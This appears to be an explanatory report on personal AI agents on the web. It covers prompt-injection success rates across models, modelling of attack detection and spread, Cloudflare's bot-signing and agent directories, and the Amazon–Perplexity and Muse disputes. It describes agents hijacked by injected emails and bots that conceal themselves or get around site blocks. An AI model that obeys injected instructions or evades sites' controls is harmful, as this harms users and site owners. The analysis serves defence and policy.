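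Open-weight models, which people can run entirely at home, are much more vulnerable to prompt injection in some comparisons. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections hidden in documents that models were given to produce compliance paperwork. The injections succeeded 84% to 90% of the time against three small open-weight models from Qwen, Meta and Mistral, compared with 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. But those three models have only seven or eight billion parameters and were already old in 2026, so the gap reflects their age and size as well as their openness.

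LivePI, a benchmark whose May 2026 results appear in Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, offers a fairer comparison. Attacks succeeded against the open-weight Kimi K2.5 16.6% of the time. That is worse than Claude Opus 4.6 (10.7%) but clearly better than GPT-5.3-Codex (27.2%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (29.6%). GLM-5, another open-weight model, scored 27.8%. Whether a model was open or closed was therefore a poor guide to its resistance. All five models failed against all 15 of the benchmark's group-chat attacks, according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*.

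Training seems to matter more than general ability for resisting prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reaches that conclusion from the competition. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with an average attack success rate of 19.6%, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 but only 8.4% of the time against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. A small model could therefore be fairly resistant if its maker invested in the training, and people with modest hardware could download and run it.

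But Kimi K2.5 is far too large for a typical home computer, and the leading closed models have improved a lot since May. Testing this autumn's open-weight models against the same attacks as Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra would show whether the gap has widened. For now, someone who wants the most resistant model has to rent it from one of a few companies.

### Noticing an attack

A host can watch for attacks across all its users. Suppose there is a 2% chance that anybody notices a given attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of noticing at least one of *n* attempts is then

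1 − 0.98^*n*.

A person who encounters one prompt injection attempt has a 2% chance of noticing it, so a host whose users encounter 200 attempts has a 98% chance of noticing at least one, and can then fix the flaw for every account.

This advantage levels off quickly when an attack is common. A host has an even chance of noticing an attack after about 35 attempts, and attempts beyond a few hundred add almost nothing. If an attack reaches one user in 100, a host with 20,000 users will see 200 attempts and do about as well as a much larger host. Size matters more for rare attacks. If an attack reaches only one user in 10,000, the host with 20,000 users will see two attempts and have a 4% chance of noticing, while a host with two million users will still see 200.

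The assumption of independence overstates the host's chance of noticing an attack. If an automated filter misses one copy of an email, it will probably miss the other 199. In the extreme case, the filter catches 2% of attack designs every time and never catches the others, so the host's chance of noticing any one design is 2%, however many copies arrive. The calculation is more accurate when the host relies on different people to notice the attack, because one of them may happen to check the outbox.

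People can also pool reports of attacks without sharing a host. If 200 OpenClaw users met the same attack and reported whatever they noticed, the project would have the same 98% chance of hearing about it. If only one in ten reported what they noticed, the chance would fall to 33%. Model vendors could also look for attacks across many harnesses, since they already receive the prompts of everyone who rents their models. Either way, somebody has to examine what the agents read, which includes private mail. A host that encrypted this material with a key only the user held, as Meta plans to do for a version of Muse, could find it harder to spot attacks.

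### One flaw, many agents

All of a host's users remain exposed to a flaw until the host fixes it. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target, and the email may work on any agent that summarises it.

The speed of the attack matters as much as the speed of detection. Suppose a host has 10,000 users, and an attacker sends each of them one message, at a rate of 1,000 an hour. Each message has a 5% chance of hijacking the user's agent and a 2% chance of being noticed by the host. On average, the host will notice the attack after about 50 messages, or three minutes. If it needs two more hours to change the harness, about 2,050 messages will have arrived and about 100 agents will have been hijacked. If the same people ran the same software at home and took a day to install the fix, all 10,000 messages would arrive first, and the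 attacker would hijack about 500 agents. But an attacker who sent every message within a minute would also hijack about 500 agents at the host, because nobody can release a fix that fast.

In this example, the agents share a flaw because they share software. Ten thousand copies of OpenClaw running at home are just as uniform as ten thousand accounts at one company. If the users were spread evenly over ten harnesses and the flaw affected only one, the attacker would hijack about 50 agents.

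Variety among agents protects them less when the weakness is in the model. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks that had beaten the most resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. An attack developed against a large host's agent may therefore also work on many self-hosted agents, though the host would at least have a security team looking for it.

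### Harness, model or maintenance

Prompt injection gives people a good reason to rent a leading model, but a weaker reason to let a company run the harness. Most of the benefit of red teaming and adversarial training is in the model itself, and users get the same model whether they run the harness on a laptop or a rented server, or use the vendor's own agent. An OpenClaw user who switches from an old local model to a leading rented one may well gain more protection than someone who moves the same old model to a managed host. Prompt injection therefore pushes users toward a few model suppliers, but they could all keep running their harnesses where they do now.

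The case for a central harness rests on filters, monitoring and quick repairs. People who host their own agents can use substitutes such as a rented filter, shared reports or automatic updates, but somebody has to build these and users have to leave them on. The main requirement is therefore well-maintained software, which a large host can provide. Self-hosted harnesses could also provide it for most people if they shipped with the sandbox on, approvals enforced and updates automatic.

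The agent's owner bears most of the loss from a prompt injection, as with OpenClaw's other security problems, and a shop cannot easily tell how well a visiting agent resists injection. The owner can therefore accept the risk, as many OpenClaw users evidently have.

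## Signed requests and Cloudflare's list of recognised agents

A shop can't inspect the filters around a visiting agent, but it can ask who runs the agent and how that operator has behaved before. In email, DKIM signatures help identify the sender, and reputation records cover its past behaviour. Cloudflare has built counterparts of both for the web. In May 2025 it proposed Web Bot Auth, a way for automated software to sign its requests, and it keeps a directory of the bots and agents it recognises. The directory is the harder obstacle for small operators, because anyone can sign requests without Cloudflare's permission but only Cloudflare can add an agent to its directory.

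### How an operator signs a request

Operators already had ways to tell a website which bot was visiting, but Cloudflare found fault with all of them. A bot can give its name in the User-Agent header, a line of text sent with each request, but anyone can copy the name, and agents that drive a Chrome browser often give Chrome's instead. An operator can publish its IP addresses, but they change over time and other services may share them. It can also agree on a password with each website, but this doesn't work for an agent that might visit any site on the web.

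Web Bot Auth instead uses a private key to sign and a public key to check the signature, as DKIM does.

1. The operator generates the two keys. Cloudflare's instructions use a common type called Ed25519 and a free program, OpenSSL.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory, a small file on a web domain it controls.
3. Before each request, the agent's software signs the name of the website it is about to visit, along with the location of the key directory and an expiry time.
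4. The receiver fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature and the expiry time. It then decides what to do with the request.

An agent shopping for printer ink might send this request, simplified here and with the long codes cut short:

```
GET /ink/black-cartridge HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 Chrome/141.0 InkHelper/1.0
Signature-Agent: keys.inkhelper.example
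Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1796428800; expires=1796429100;
  keyid="k7Qd..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=mB3x...
```

The `Signature-Agent` line points the shop to the directory containing the public key, and `keyid` is a fingerprint that identifies the right key if there are several. `@authority` stands for the website's name, shop.example. The two long numbers are times in seconds, 300 apart, so the signature expires after five minutes.

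Because the signature covers the website's name, a dishonest shop that receives it cannot reuse it to pose as the agent at a bank. In this minimal form, the signature does not cover the page address or anything the agent types into a form, but the encryption that websites already use protects those in transit.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that the sender held the private key matching the public key at keys.inkhelper.example. The shop can therefore keep a record for that operator even if its IP addresses change. But a scraper can sign its requests as easily as an honest agent can, and the shop can still refuse either. *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's comparison with a driving licence, which shows that someone passed a test but not that they will drive responsibly.

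The signature also does not identify the agent's user. OpenAI signed every request from Operator, its earlier browsing agent, so a website could tell that a request came from OpenAI but not which customer had asked for it.

If a self-hosted agent works for one person and signs with a key on that person's domain, the signature identifies its user to every site it visits, and the sites could combine their records. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) asks why anyone wants to identify agents and how identification affects the people the agents act for. For someone who hosts an agent at home for privacy, the loss of privacy may outweigh the benefits of signing. Anonymous credentials could avoid this problem, as a later section explains.

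Websites can check signatures without relying on Cloudflare's service. Cloudflare published code that lets site owners do it on their own servers, and Edge, another network company, offers signature checking as a service. Edge calls adoption "early and uneven" and cites Google, which signs requests from its AI browsing agent but not from Googlebot, its search crawler.

The general signing method, HTTP Message Signatures, is a published standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), but the rules for using it with bots are still drafts. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation, updated on 27 August 2026, relies on one draft for the key directory and another for the signatures. wal.sh's *Bot Operator Contract Surface* lists version 05 of the main design document. Operators can sign requests today but may have to adjust their software before the IETF finalizes the drafts.

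### Verified bots and signed agents

Cloudflare sorts the automated visitors it recognises into verified bots and signed agents. A verified bot works for its operator, as a search engine's crawler does. A signed agent generally takes its instructions from individual users, and the platform it browses from signs its requests. Lee gives two of Cloudflare's own products as examples. Browser Rendering, a remote browser that customers control, is a signed agent. URL Scanner uses Browser Rendering to examine web pages, but it is a verified bot because Cloudflare directs it and gives it its own signature.

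When Cloudflare introduced signed agents in August 2025, it listed ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Browser Rendering. Goose is an open-source agent from the payments company Block, and a Block engineer told Cloudflare that it was built to run locally. So the category is not limited to agents whose harness runs in a company's cloud. But Cloudflare requires the agent's infrastructure or remote browser to sign the requests, which is hard for software that people run at home. Block could not safely put its private key into every copy of Goose, because anyone could extract the key and sign as Block. A local agent can get around this by browsing through a listed remote browser, though websites then see requests from the browser company.

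An operator applies for one of the two lists through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard. BotBase is the current version of Cloudflare's directory, and *BotBase for Operators* (2026) announced in August that applicants could track and edit their submissions and declare how their bots use a site's content.

Applicants also have to send enough traffic. In January 2025, Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains. One web page can trigger dozens of requests for images and scripts. At 40 requests a page, an agent would reach 1,000 requests after 25 pages. But Cloudflare can count only the requests that reach its network. If a fifth of them did, the agent would have to open about 125 pages a day.

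A busy personal agent might manage that for a while. But Agent Community notes that Cloudflare delists agents whose traffic stops and restores them when it resumes. An agent whose owner went on holiday for a fortnight might therefore lose its place on the list until the owner came back.

Cloudflare has the minimum because it looks for bots in a sample of its traffic, and a bot that sends very few requests would not show up there. Signatures weaken that reason, because Cloudflare can check signed requests however few a bot sends. But even without the minimum, a directory with separate entries for tens of thousands of OpenClaw owners would be little help to a shopkeeper deciding which agents to admit.

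The OpenClaw project could apply on behalf of them all, but the conditions for staying listed would be hard to meet. Cloudflare removes a service from its allowlist if the service leaves vulnerabilities unpatched, if an attacker takes over its IP addresses or if its traffic does not match its stated purpose. An organisation that repeatedly violates the rules can lose verified status for all its bots and agents. A company that hosts an agent can update every copy in an afternoon, but the OpenClaw foundation cannot make its users install updates. Tens of thousands of them had left their gateways exposed to the internet.

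### Agents that are not on the list

An agent that is not on the list can still get into a site. According to Agent Community, Cloudflare uses a signature as one input to a system that also scores traffic, looks for telltale technical details and applies each customer's rules. That system appears to treat an unlisted agent like any other unknown visitor. If the agent uses an ordinary browser over a home connection, it may look much like its owner. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, that some agents "may be indistinguishable from the customer".

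An agent that signs its requests can no longer pass as a human visitor. Browser Rendering signs its requests, and Cloudflare always gives it a bot score of 1, at the automated end of the scale. A site that blocks all low scores would need a separate rule to admit it. Sample code from Edge, a different system, creates the same incentive not to sign. It sends verified agents to a channel for software, admits unsigned visitors who score at least 40 for seeming human, and blocks the rest, so an unsigned agent that browses enough like a person is treated as one.

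Recognition can also make an agent easier to refuse. In July 2026, Cloudflare gave all customers separate controls for search, training and agent bots (*Your site, your rules*, 2026). TinyFish's *The counterparty reflex* describes a new Cloudflare default, set for 15 September, that would block agents and training crawlers on pages with advertising but admit search crawlers. The default applied to new domains and to free customers who had not changed their settings. A publisher who earns money when people look at advertisements has an obvious reason to accept it, however well an agent behaves.

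In November, Cloudflare added controls for individual personal agents. AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026) reports that site owners can see how many requests each agent sends, and can allow each agent that Cloudflare supports, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with ads.

These controls put recognised agents at a disadvantage on pages that depend on advertising. Recognised agents may have the advantage on pages where someone logs in or pays, because an owner worried about fraud has more reason to require agents to identify themselves. Lists of recognised agents are therefore most likely to push people towards large hosts for tasks that involve money or accounts, where a failed visit also does the user the most harm.

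### Scoring bots after approval

Until recently, Cloudflare mostly checked a bot when its operator applied. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), published on 16 October, describes a system that continues checking bots afterwards. The system checks whether a bot obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site owner tells crawlers which pages to avoid. It also checks whether the bot slows down when a site returns error code 429, which means the bot has sent too many requests.

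Cloudflare will use the results to place each verified bot in a trust band and identify the behaviour behind the placement. It distinguishes trust from risk, which is the chance that a particular request is harmful. A single suspicious request may raise the estimated risk, but only consistent behaviour over time changes the trust band. AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds ongoing behavior checks to Verified Bot status* (2026) reports that Cloudflare has not published a numerical scale.

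The system already runs inside Cloudflare, but customers cannot use it yet. Cloudflare plans to publish the bands on Radar, its public site for internet statistics, and later let customers choose the lowest band they will accept. Rijo reports that Cloudflare has set no date.

Cloudflare had already punished a well-known AI search company, Perplexity, for its bot's conduct. In 2025 it removed the bot from its verified list after finding that the bot had sought content from sites that had opted out of scraping and had then tried to get around their blocks. Trust bands would let Cloudflare lower a bot's standing by degrees instead of removing it outright, and perhaps notice such behaviour sooner.

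The system covers verified bots, and personal agents mostly belong to the other category. If Cloudflare extended the system to personal agents, the 429 test would still work, since any software can overload a site. The robots.txt test would be more contentious, because site owners write those rules mainly for crawlers that copy thousands of pages. Someone who sends an agent to buy one cartridge may reasonably expect it to visit any page a human shopper could.

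Small agents would also take much longer to earn a score. Suppose that sites answer one request in 1,000 with a 429, and that Cloudflare needs 30 such answers to score an agent. A host that sends a million requests a day would reach 30 in about 43 minutes. A home agent that sends 50 a day would need 600 days. Low-volume senders faced the same difficulty in the email calculation, and a valid signature does not remove it. Cloudflare could give new agents a provisional band, but then an operator with a bad record could start again under a new key.

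### Identifying the user behind an agent

Signatures and trust bands both describe the agent's operator. Bryan Becker's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)*, published by Cloudflare on 5 November 2026, discusses the user instead. It lists 14 problems that agents cause for websites, including disputed purchases, abused passwords and articles read without anyone seeing the ads. Most arise because a hosted agent stands between the website and the agent's user.

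Like agents, VPNs and other proxies act as intermediaries between people and websites. A website that distrusted a VPN could block it and ask visitors to turn it off. Becker argues that this will stop working once most traffic comes from agents. Rijo points out that Cloudflare gives neither a figure for current agent traffic nor a date for that change, so for now a site can still block agents without losing much business if few of its customers use them.

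Becker's answer is the Intermediation Principle, which holds that users and websites should keep their business relationship and their security responsibilities when an agent comes between them. A shop should be able to recognise a returning customer, serve that customer and hold them responsible for a false claim, just as if they had visited in person. The principle also requires operators to ensure that a website can recognise both the agent and its operator and hold them accountable, because an agent can work around the clock and in parallel, which no human visitor could. Cloudflare also proposes a four-level scale of user identity. Websites would probably apply it differently, since a bank has to know far more about a visitor than a recipe site does.

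Sites can already use hashed user IDs to act against one account behind a shared agent. According to Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026), Cloudflare generates these IDs at its edge, on the servers between visitors and a customer's site. The agent's operator therefore does not have to issue them. The IDs presumably work only where users have accounts, so they would not help a shop deal with guests.

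Judging the account can help small operators. If a customer of ten years logs in through an agent, the shop can check that customer's history, and it makes little difference whether the harness runs at Meta or on the customer's laptop. New customers have no history with the shop, and an agent comparing prices at a dozen unfamiliar shops will usually be a new customer at most of them.

Cloudflare also announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition but did not name its members. The coalition will take the work on agent identity to standards bodies, including the IETF. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, an academic proposal from 2025, shows what such a standard could look like. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind many "sign in with" buttons, so that a person can give an agent limited permissions and others can later trace who authorised what. For example,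 someone might let an agent spend up to £40 at one shop until Friday.

Loosemore would have a service check three things in order before it carries out an important request: the operator's signature, whether the person's permission covers the action, and the service's own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the customer. The limits still apply if a prompt injection has taken over the agent or the agent never declared itself. They also help small operators more than any list could, because they reduce the damage a shop risks by admitting an agent it doesn't know.

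Agreement on a single standard may take a while. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) reports that three sessions at the IETF's November meeting dealt with agent identity and related questions, including an exploratory session on tracing delegation. Flanagan also lists several other bodies working on aspects of AI, including ISO and the OpenID Foundation.

### Agents on the user's own machine

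Becker's main argument does not cover agents on the user's own device, such as OpenClaw, because websites lose much less information about customers who use these agents. When an agent drives the browser on its owner's laptop, the website still sees the owner's connection, device and saved logins.

But the distinction depends on where the software runs, and many people run OpenClaw on rented servers. Their requests come from a data-centre address, as a hosted agent's would, but the website's owner has no company to complain to. These users could be worst off, because they have neither a recognised operator nor a home connection.

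The owner of a local agent can leave its requests unsigned, which works as long as websites do not notice the agent or do not mind it. Signing with a personal key is more candid and costs almost nothing. A shop that checks signatures itself could then build up a record for the agent, but the owner would give up some privacy, and signing would not put the agent on Cloudflare's list. Cloudflare's *Building a better Internet with responsible AI bot principles* also calls for each AI company to disclose the legal entity responsible for its bot and a point of contact. This is an ordinary request to make of a company, but someone running an agent at home might have to publish their own name and contact details.

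The owner can also have the agent browse through a listed company such as Browserbase. The agent then uses that company's signature and shares its reputation, which other customers can damage.

### Counterparts in email

Email receivers have equivalents for most of these tools.

| Purpose | Email | Web requests |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the sender | DKIM signature, with the public key in the domain's DNS | Web Bot Auth signature, with the public key in a web directory |
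| Name bad senders | Blocklists such as Spamhaus | BotBase entries for bots that misbehave |
| Recognise good senders | Each receiver's private reputation records | Cloudflare's public lists of verified bots and signed agents |
| Learn from conduct | Spam complaints | Responses to robots.txt and 429 errors |
| Act on one user | The sender's provider closes an account | The website acts on a hashed user ID |

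Web Bot Auth is very similar to DKIM. Both give the sender a stable name tied to a domain, and operators of any size can use them. Signing should be the easy part of running a small agent, as authentication was for small mail servers.

The lists differ more. Spamhaus lists bad senders, so a mail server passes that check by being absent, whereas an agent has to be on Cloudflare's list of signed agents to benefit from it. A new mail server starts off clear of the public blocklists, unless it has inherited a bad address, but it still has to overcome each receiver's private doubts. BotBase somewhat resembles a blocklist, though. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* explains that the older directory held only good bots, while BotBase can also track bad ones, and that Cloudflare withdraws verified status from bots that abuse its trust.

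Complaint feedback has the weakest counterpart in Cloudflare's system. Spam reports tell an email provider that a message was unwanted, and one careless report can badly hurt somebody who sends five messages a day. Cloudflare's system measures whether a bot followed instructions, which no single annoyed recipient can distort. But this only covers how a bot treats websites, so an agent that used stolen cards could score well if it kept its request rate reasonable. Shops would have to supply evidence of fraud from their own records.

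Cloudflare is more open about which bots and agents it trusts than the large mail providers, which never told Carlos Fenollosa why they discarded his mail. Anyone can look up Cloudflare's verified bots and signed agents on Radar, and if it publishes the trust bands, operators will be able to see why they have lost standing.

### The gatekeeper dispute

Soon after Cloudflare introduced signed agents, the blogger positiveblue called the scheme "a wolf in sheep's clothing" in *Cloudflare's Signed Agents System Criticized as Internet Gatekeeping*, objecting that people who build for the web should not have to ask one company for permission. A protocol lets any two parties communicate if they both follow its rules, whereas an approval list lets a third party decide whether they can.

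Agent Community takes a milder view, describing the list as both quality control for Cloudflare's paying customers and gatekeeping for the wider web.

Cloudflare says it supplies open tools and leaves the decisions to site owners. Its *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes Web Bot Auth as a way for a bot to identify itself to any site, so that publishers can choose which bots to allow. Site owners can check signatures without Cloudflare, and those who use Cloudflare can override its defaults for each category of bot. In an April essay, Cloudflare (2026) added that sites need to know more than whether a visitor is human, since "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans".

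That defence works well for the signing standard but less well for the list. Many small sites use Cloudflare because they have nobody to make such decisions. Ingram, in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, credits the company with making it easier to run a website without a whole security team. The same convenience makes its defaults powerful. If a florist never opens the settings page, Cloudflare has in effect decided which agents may read the shop's pages, even though the florist was free to choose differently.

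Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in which rival platforms it recognises, because it sells Browser Rendering to people who build agents and runs OpenClaw on its own network through Moltworker. The list has shown little sign of favouritism so far, since the first group included Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which offer similar remote browsers. Neglect is a more realistic danger for self-hosters, because Cloudflare has customers asking it to recognise ChatGPT and Muse, but hardly any will ask it to recognise one person's agent.

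A directory run by a neutral body would remove the conflict of interest, but one list might still dominate. Li and colleagues found that most domains using email blocklists relied on Spamhaus, and site owners might likewise settle on whichever directory others already trusted. They could at least stop using it easily, just as a mail administrator can drop Spamhaus by editing a few lines of configuration without changing the rest of the server. By contrast, most sites on Cloudflare get both the list and the filter from Cloudflare.

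## Shops that admit or refuse agents: Amazon, Perplexity and Meta

A small shop may never open Cloudflare's settings page, but Amazon decides for itself which agents may use its shop. It sued Perplexity over an agent that works through a browser on the customer's own computer. It also blocked Meta's Muse, which runs in Meta's cloud, in the month Muse launched. If shops treated agents the way email providers treat mail servers, Amazon should have been more willing to admit Muse, because it runs in a large company's cloud.

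### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant. If a user asks it to find printer ink on Amazon, Comet requests the page over the user's own connection, as any browser would, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page, and Comet carries them out on the user's computer.

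According to ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, Amazon requires an agent to name itself in the User-Agent header and to answer truthfully when a page checks whether the visitor is human. The agent must not imitate human behaviour or get around CAPTCHAs. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) adds that Amazon's terms confine agents to the public parts of its site. An agent that obeyed these rules could therefore compare prices but not log in to its user's account and buy anything.

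The two companies had argued about this before. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025) reports that Perplexity had agreed to stop about a year earlier, then started again when it released Comet. Perplexity also declined to identify the Assistant in the header, which would have let Amazon block it. In its complaint, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon accuses Perplexity of deliberately configuring Comet to hide the agent's activity. Perplexity answers that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's summary in *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. On this view, a customer who may log in and buy something may also have an agent do it.

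### What the courts decided

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information that way and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year. Perplexity had its customers' permission, but Amazon had refused, so the case seemed to depend on whose permission counted.

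A 2016 precedent, Facebook v. Power Ventures, favoured Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords with that third party. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained there. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect and kept it on hold during the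 appeal.

Perplexity's main argument avoided the conflict over permission. It wrote that the only relevant access "was by users of the Comet browser, not by Perplexity" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Three judges had to decide who counted under the law as the user of Amazon's computers.

On 4 August 2026 they agreed with Perplexity. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains the reasoning, which is roughly as follows.

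1. To access a computer, under an earlier Supreme Court decision, is to enter the system or a part of it.
2. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorisation, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, so it cannot be the one gaining access.
3. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but this does not take it into Amazon's servers. The user's browser goes there, so the user is the one who accesses them.

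The third step depends on how Comet works, and here the judges drew on EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined. The judges treated Power Ventures as a different case because that company's own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook. The Californian claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals for using an AI-assisted browser, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak too. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that Amazon argued the Assistant might not pick the best price or product, and that the judges found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing.

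Amazon petitioned the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents that go wrong, according to a summary by MLex (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September.

The case then went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of falsely telling the appeals court that its servers did not contact Amazon's. If Amazon can show that they did, it will undermine the August ruling, which depended on there being no such contact.

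A contract claim could succeed where the hacking claim failed. Ropes & Gray point to the case of hiQ, which collected public data from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA in 2022, but a district court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

### What the ruling means for agents at home

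OpenClaw on a laptop with a rented model works much like Comet, since the model vendor never contacts the shop. By the court's reasoning, the owner accesses Amazon. The OpenClaw foundation is even less involved than Perplexity, because it doesn't supply the instructions. The ruling should make it harder for shops to use hacking law against the makers of self-hosted agents, at least in the western states.

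The legal position is less clear for someone who runs OpenClaw on a rented server, because the requests no longer pass through a computer in the owner's home. Cooley warns that agents carry more legal risk when they bypass the user's computer. But that warning is for companies that run agents for other people, and someone who rents a server for their own agent still controls it.

Greater autonomy could also change the result. The judges noted that the Assistant needed the user's direction, but OpenClaw's heartbeat can wake an agent without a request. An agent that notices the ink is low and orders more is still following its owner's wishes, but a court might find that less obvious than if the owner had just asked for ink. The judges left such cases open, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI."

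The ruling protects the toolmaker by treating the user as the one who acts, which could leave the user exposed. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision, but in the same post the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against customers. A footnote in the opinion says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users. Suing someone over an ink cartridge would cost Amazon far more than it could recover, but it could close that person's account at very little cost. Losing the account may be the more serious threat for a self-hoster who has bought from Amazon for years.

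Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG routed their requests through its own network addresses to avoid blocks. A service that routes other people's agents through its own addresses may therefore face more legal risk than one that only publishes software.

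The ruling does not oblige Amazon to serve agents. Amazon can still detect and block them by technical means, which work best against agents whose traffic is easy to recognise.

### The block on Muse

Meta's Muse was such an agent. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported on 20 September 2026 that Amazon had blocked it. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a pop-up message saying that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the Conditions of Use. Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse. Meta had refused, as *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026) also reports.

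Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared Muse with food delivery apps and online travel agencies. She said such services should work openly and "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Constantin lists several more specific complaints, most of which could be remedied without excluding agents.

| Amazon's complaint | A possible remedy |
|---|---|
| Meta did not say that Muse would use the shop | Advance notice |
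| Muse does not identify itself while browsing | A name in the header, or signed requests |
| Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details | A limited login that the customer can cancel |
| Muse collects data from customers' accounts | Access only to the pages a task needs |
| Muse bypasses personalised pages and shows products that ignore the customer's history | None, unless Muse uses Amazon's recommendations |

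When it launched Muse, Meta had already said that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because it uses them from secure storage. This only partly answers Amazon's complaint about logins, since the storage still belongs to Meta's service. Constantin reports that Meta did not respond to three news organisations that asked about the block.

Amazon managed to block Meta's agent, Muse, even though Amazon says it did not identify itself. This may be because Muse's requests come from Meta's cloud. An agent that runs at home would be harder to block without also blocking some human customers. The August ruling also favours agents that run at home. It helps Meta less than it helps Perplexity, because Meta's own machines contact the shop.

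But the advantage comes from where the agent's traffic enters the internet, and a hosted agent can use the same connection. OpenAI's dots can already work on their owner's laptop with permission, and Meta could give Muse a similar option. Customers could then get around the block without running a harness themselves.

### Shared rules for admitting agents

In October 2026 Meta, Walmart, Stripe, the customer-service software company Sierra and others announced the Personal Agent Protocol, which covers how personal agents sign in at businesses. Its value to self-hosters depends on who has to vouch for the agent. If the business relies on the customer's own account, a person running OpenClaw could approve their agent just as they would approve an app. If the business requires a recognised operator to vouch for the agent, that person would have to find a company willing to do it. Both designs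 could use the same cryptography, so an open specification would not by itself guarantee that self-hosters could take part.

TSG's *Google Takes Agentic Retail into Chat* reports that Google also developed its "universal commerce protocol" with retailers including Walmart, Target and Shopify, and that about 20 payments companies endorsed it. Large shops evidently disagree about whether outside agents are a threat, and Walmart may hope to gain customers from a competitor that turns agents away.

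Card networks approach the problem through payments. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* offers merchants a cryptographic way to distinguish "Visa-approved AI agents" from malicious bots. Merchants check the proof, while Visa decides which agents to approve. The page is also open to independent developers, so a small company can build for the scheme, but its agent would still need Visa's approval to count as trusted. If Visa vets each operator separately, an agent with one user will face the same difficulty as it does with Cloudflare's list.

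Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which it built with Google, focuses on what the customer approved. AAIF's *How does agentic commerce work* describes how Verifiable Intent complements Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records approvals in signed documents called mandates. If a customer tells an agent to buy running shoes for no more than £80, an open mandate records that limit. When the agent finds a pair for £72, a closed mandate ties the approval to that checkout and payment. The shop and the card issuer can each check the record, and either could use it later if the customer denied having agreed to the purchase.

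This kind of evidence helps a small operator more than a list of approved agents does, because a shop that can prove what the customer authorised has less need to know the operator's track record. A thief using a stolen account could also sign a mandate, but shops already face the risk of stolen accounts with human shoppers.

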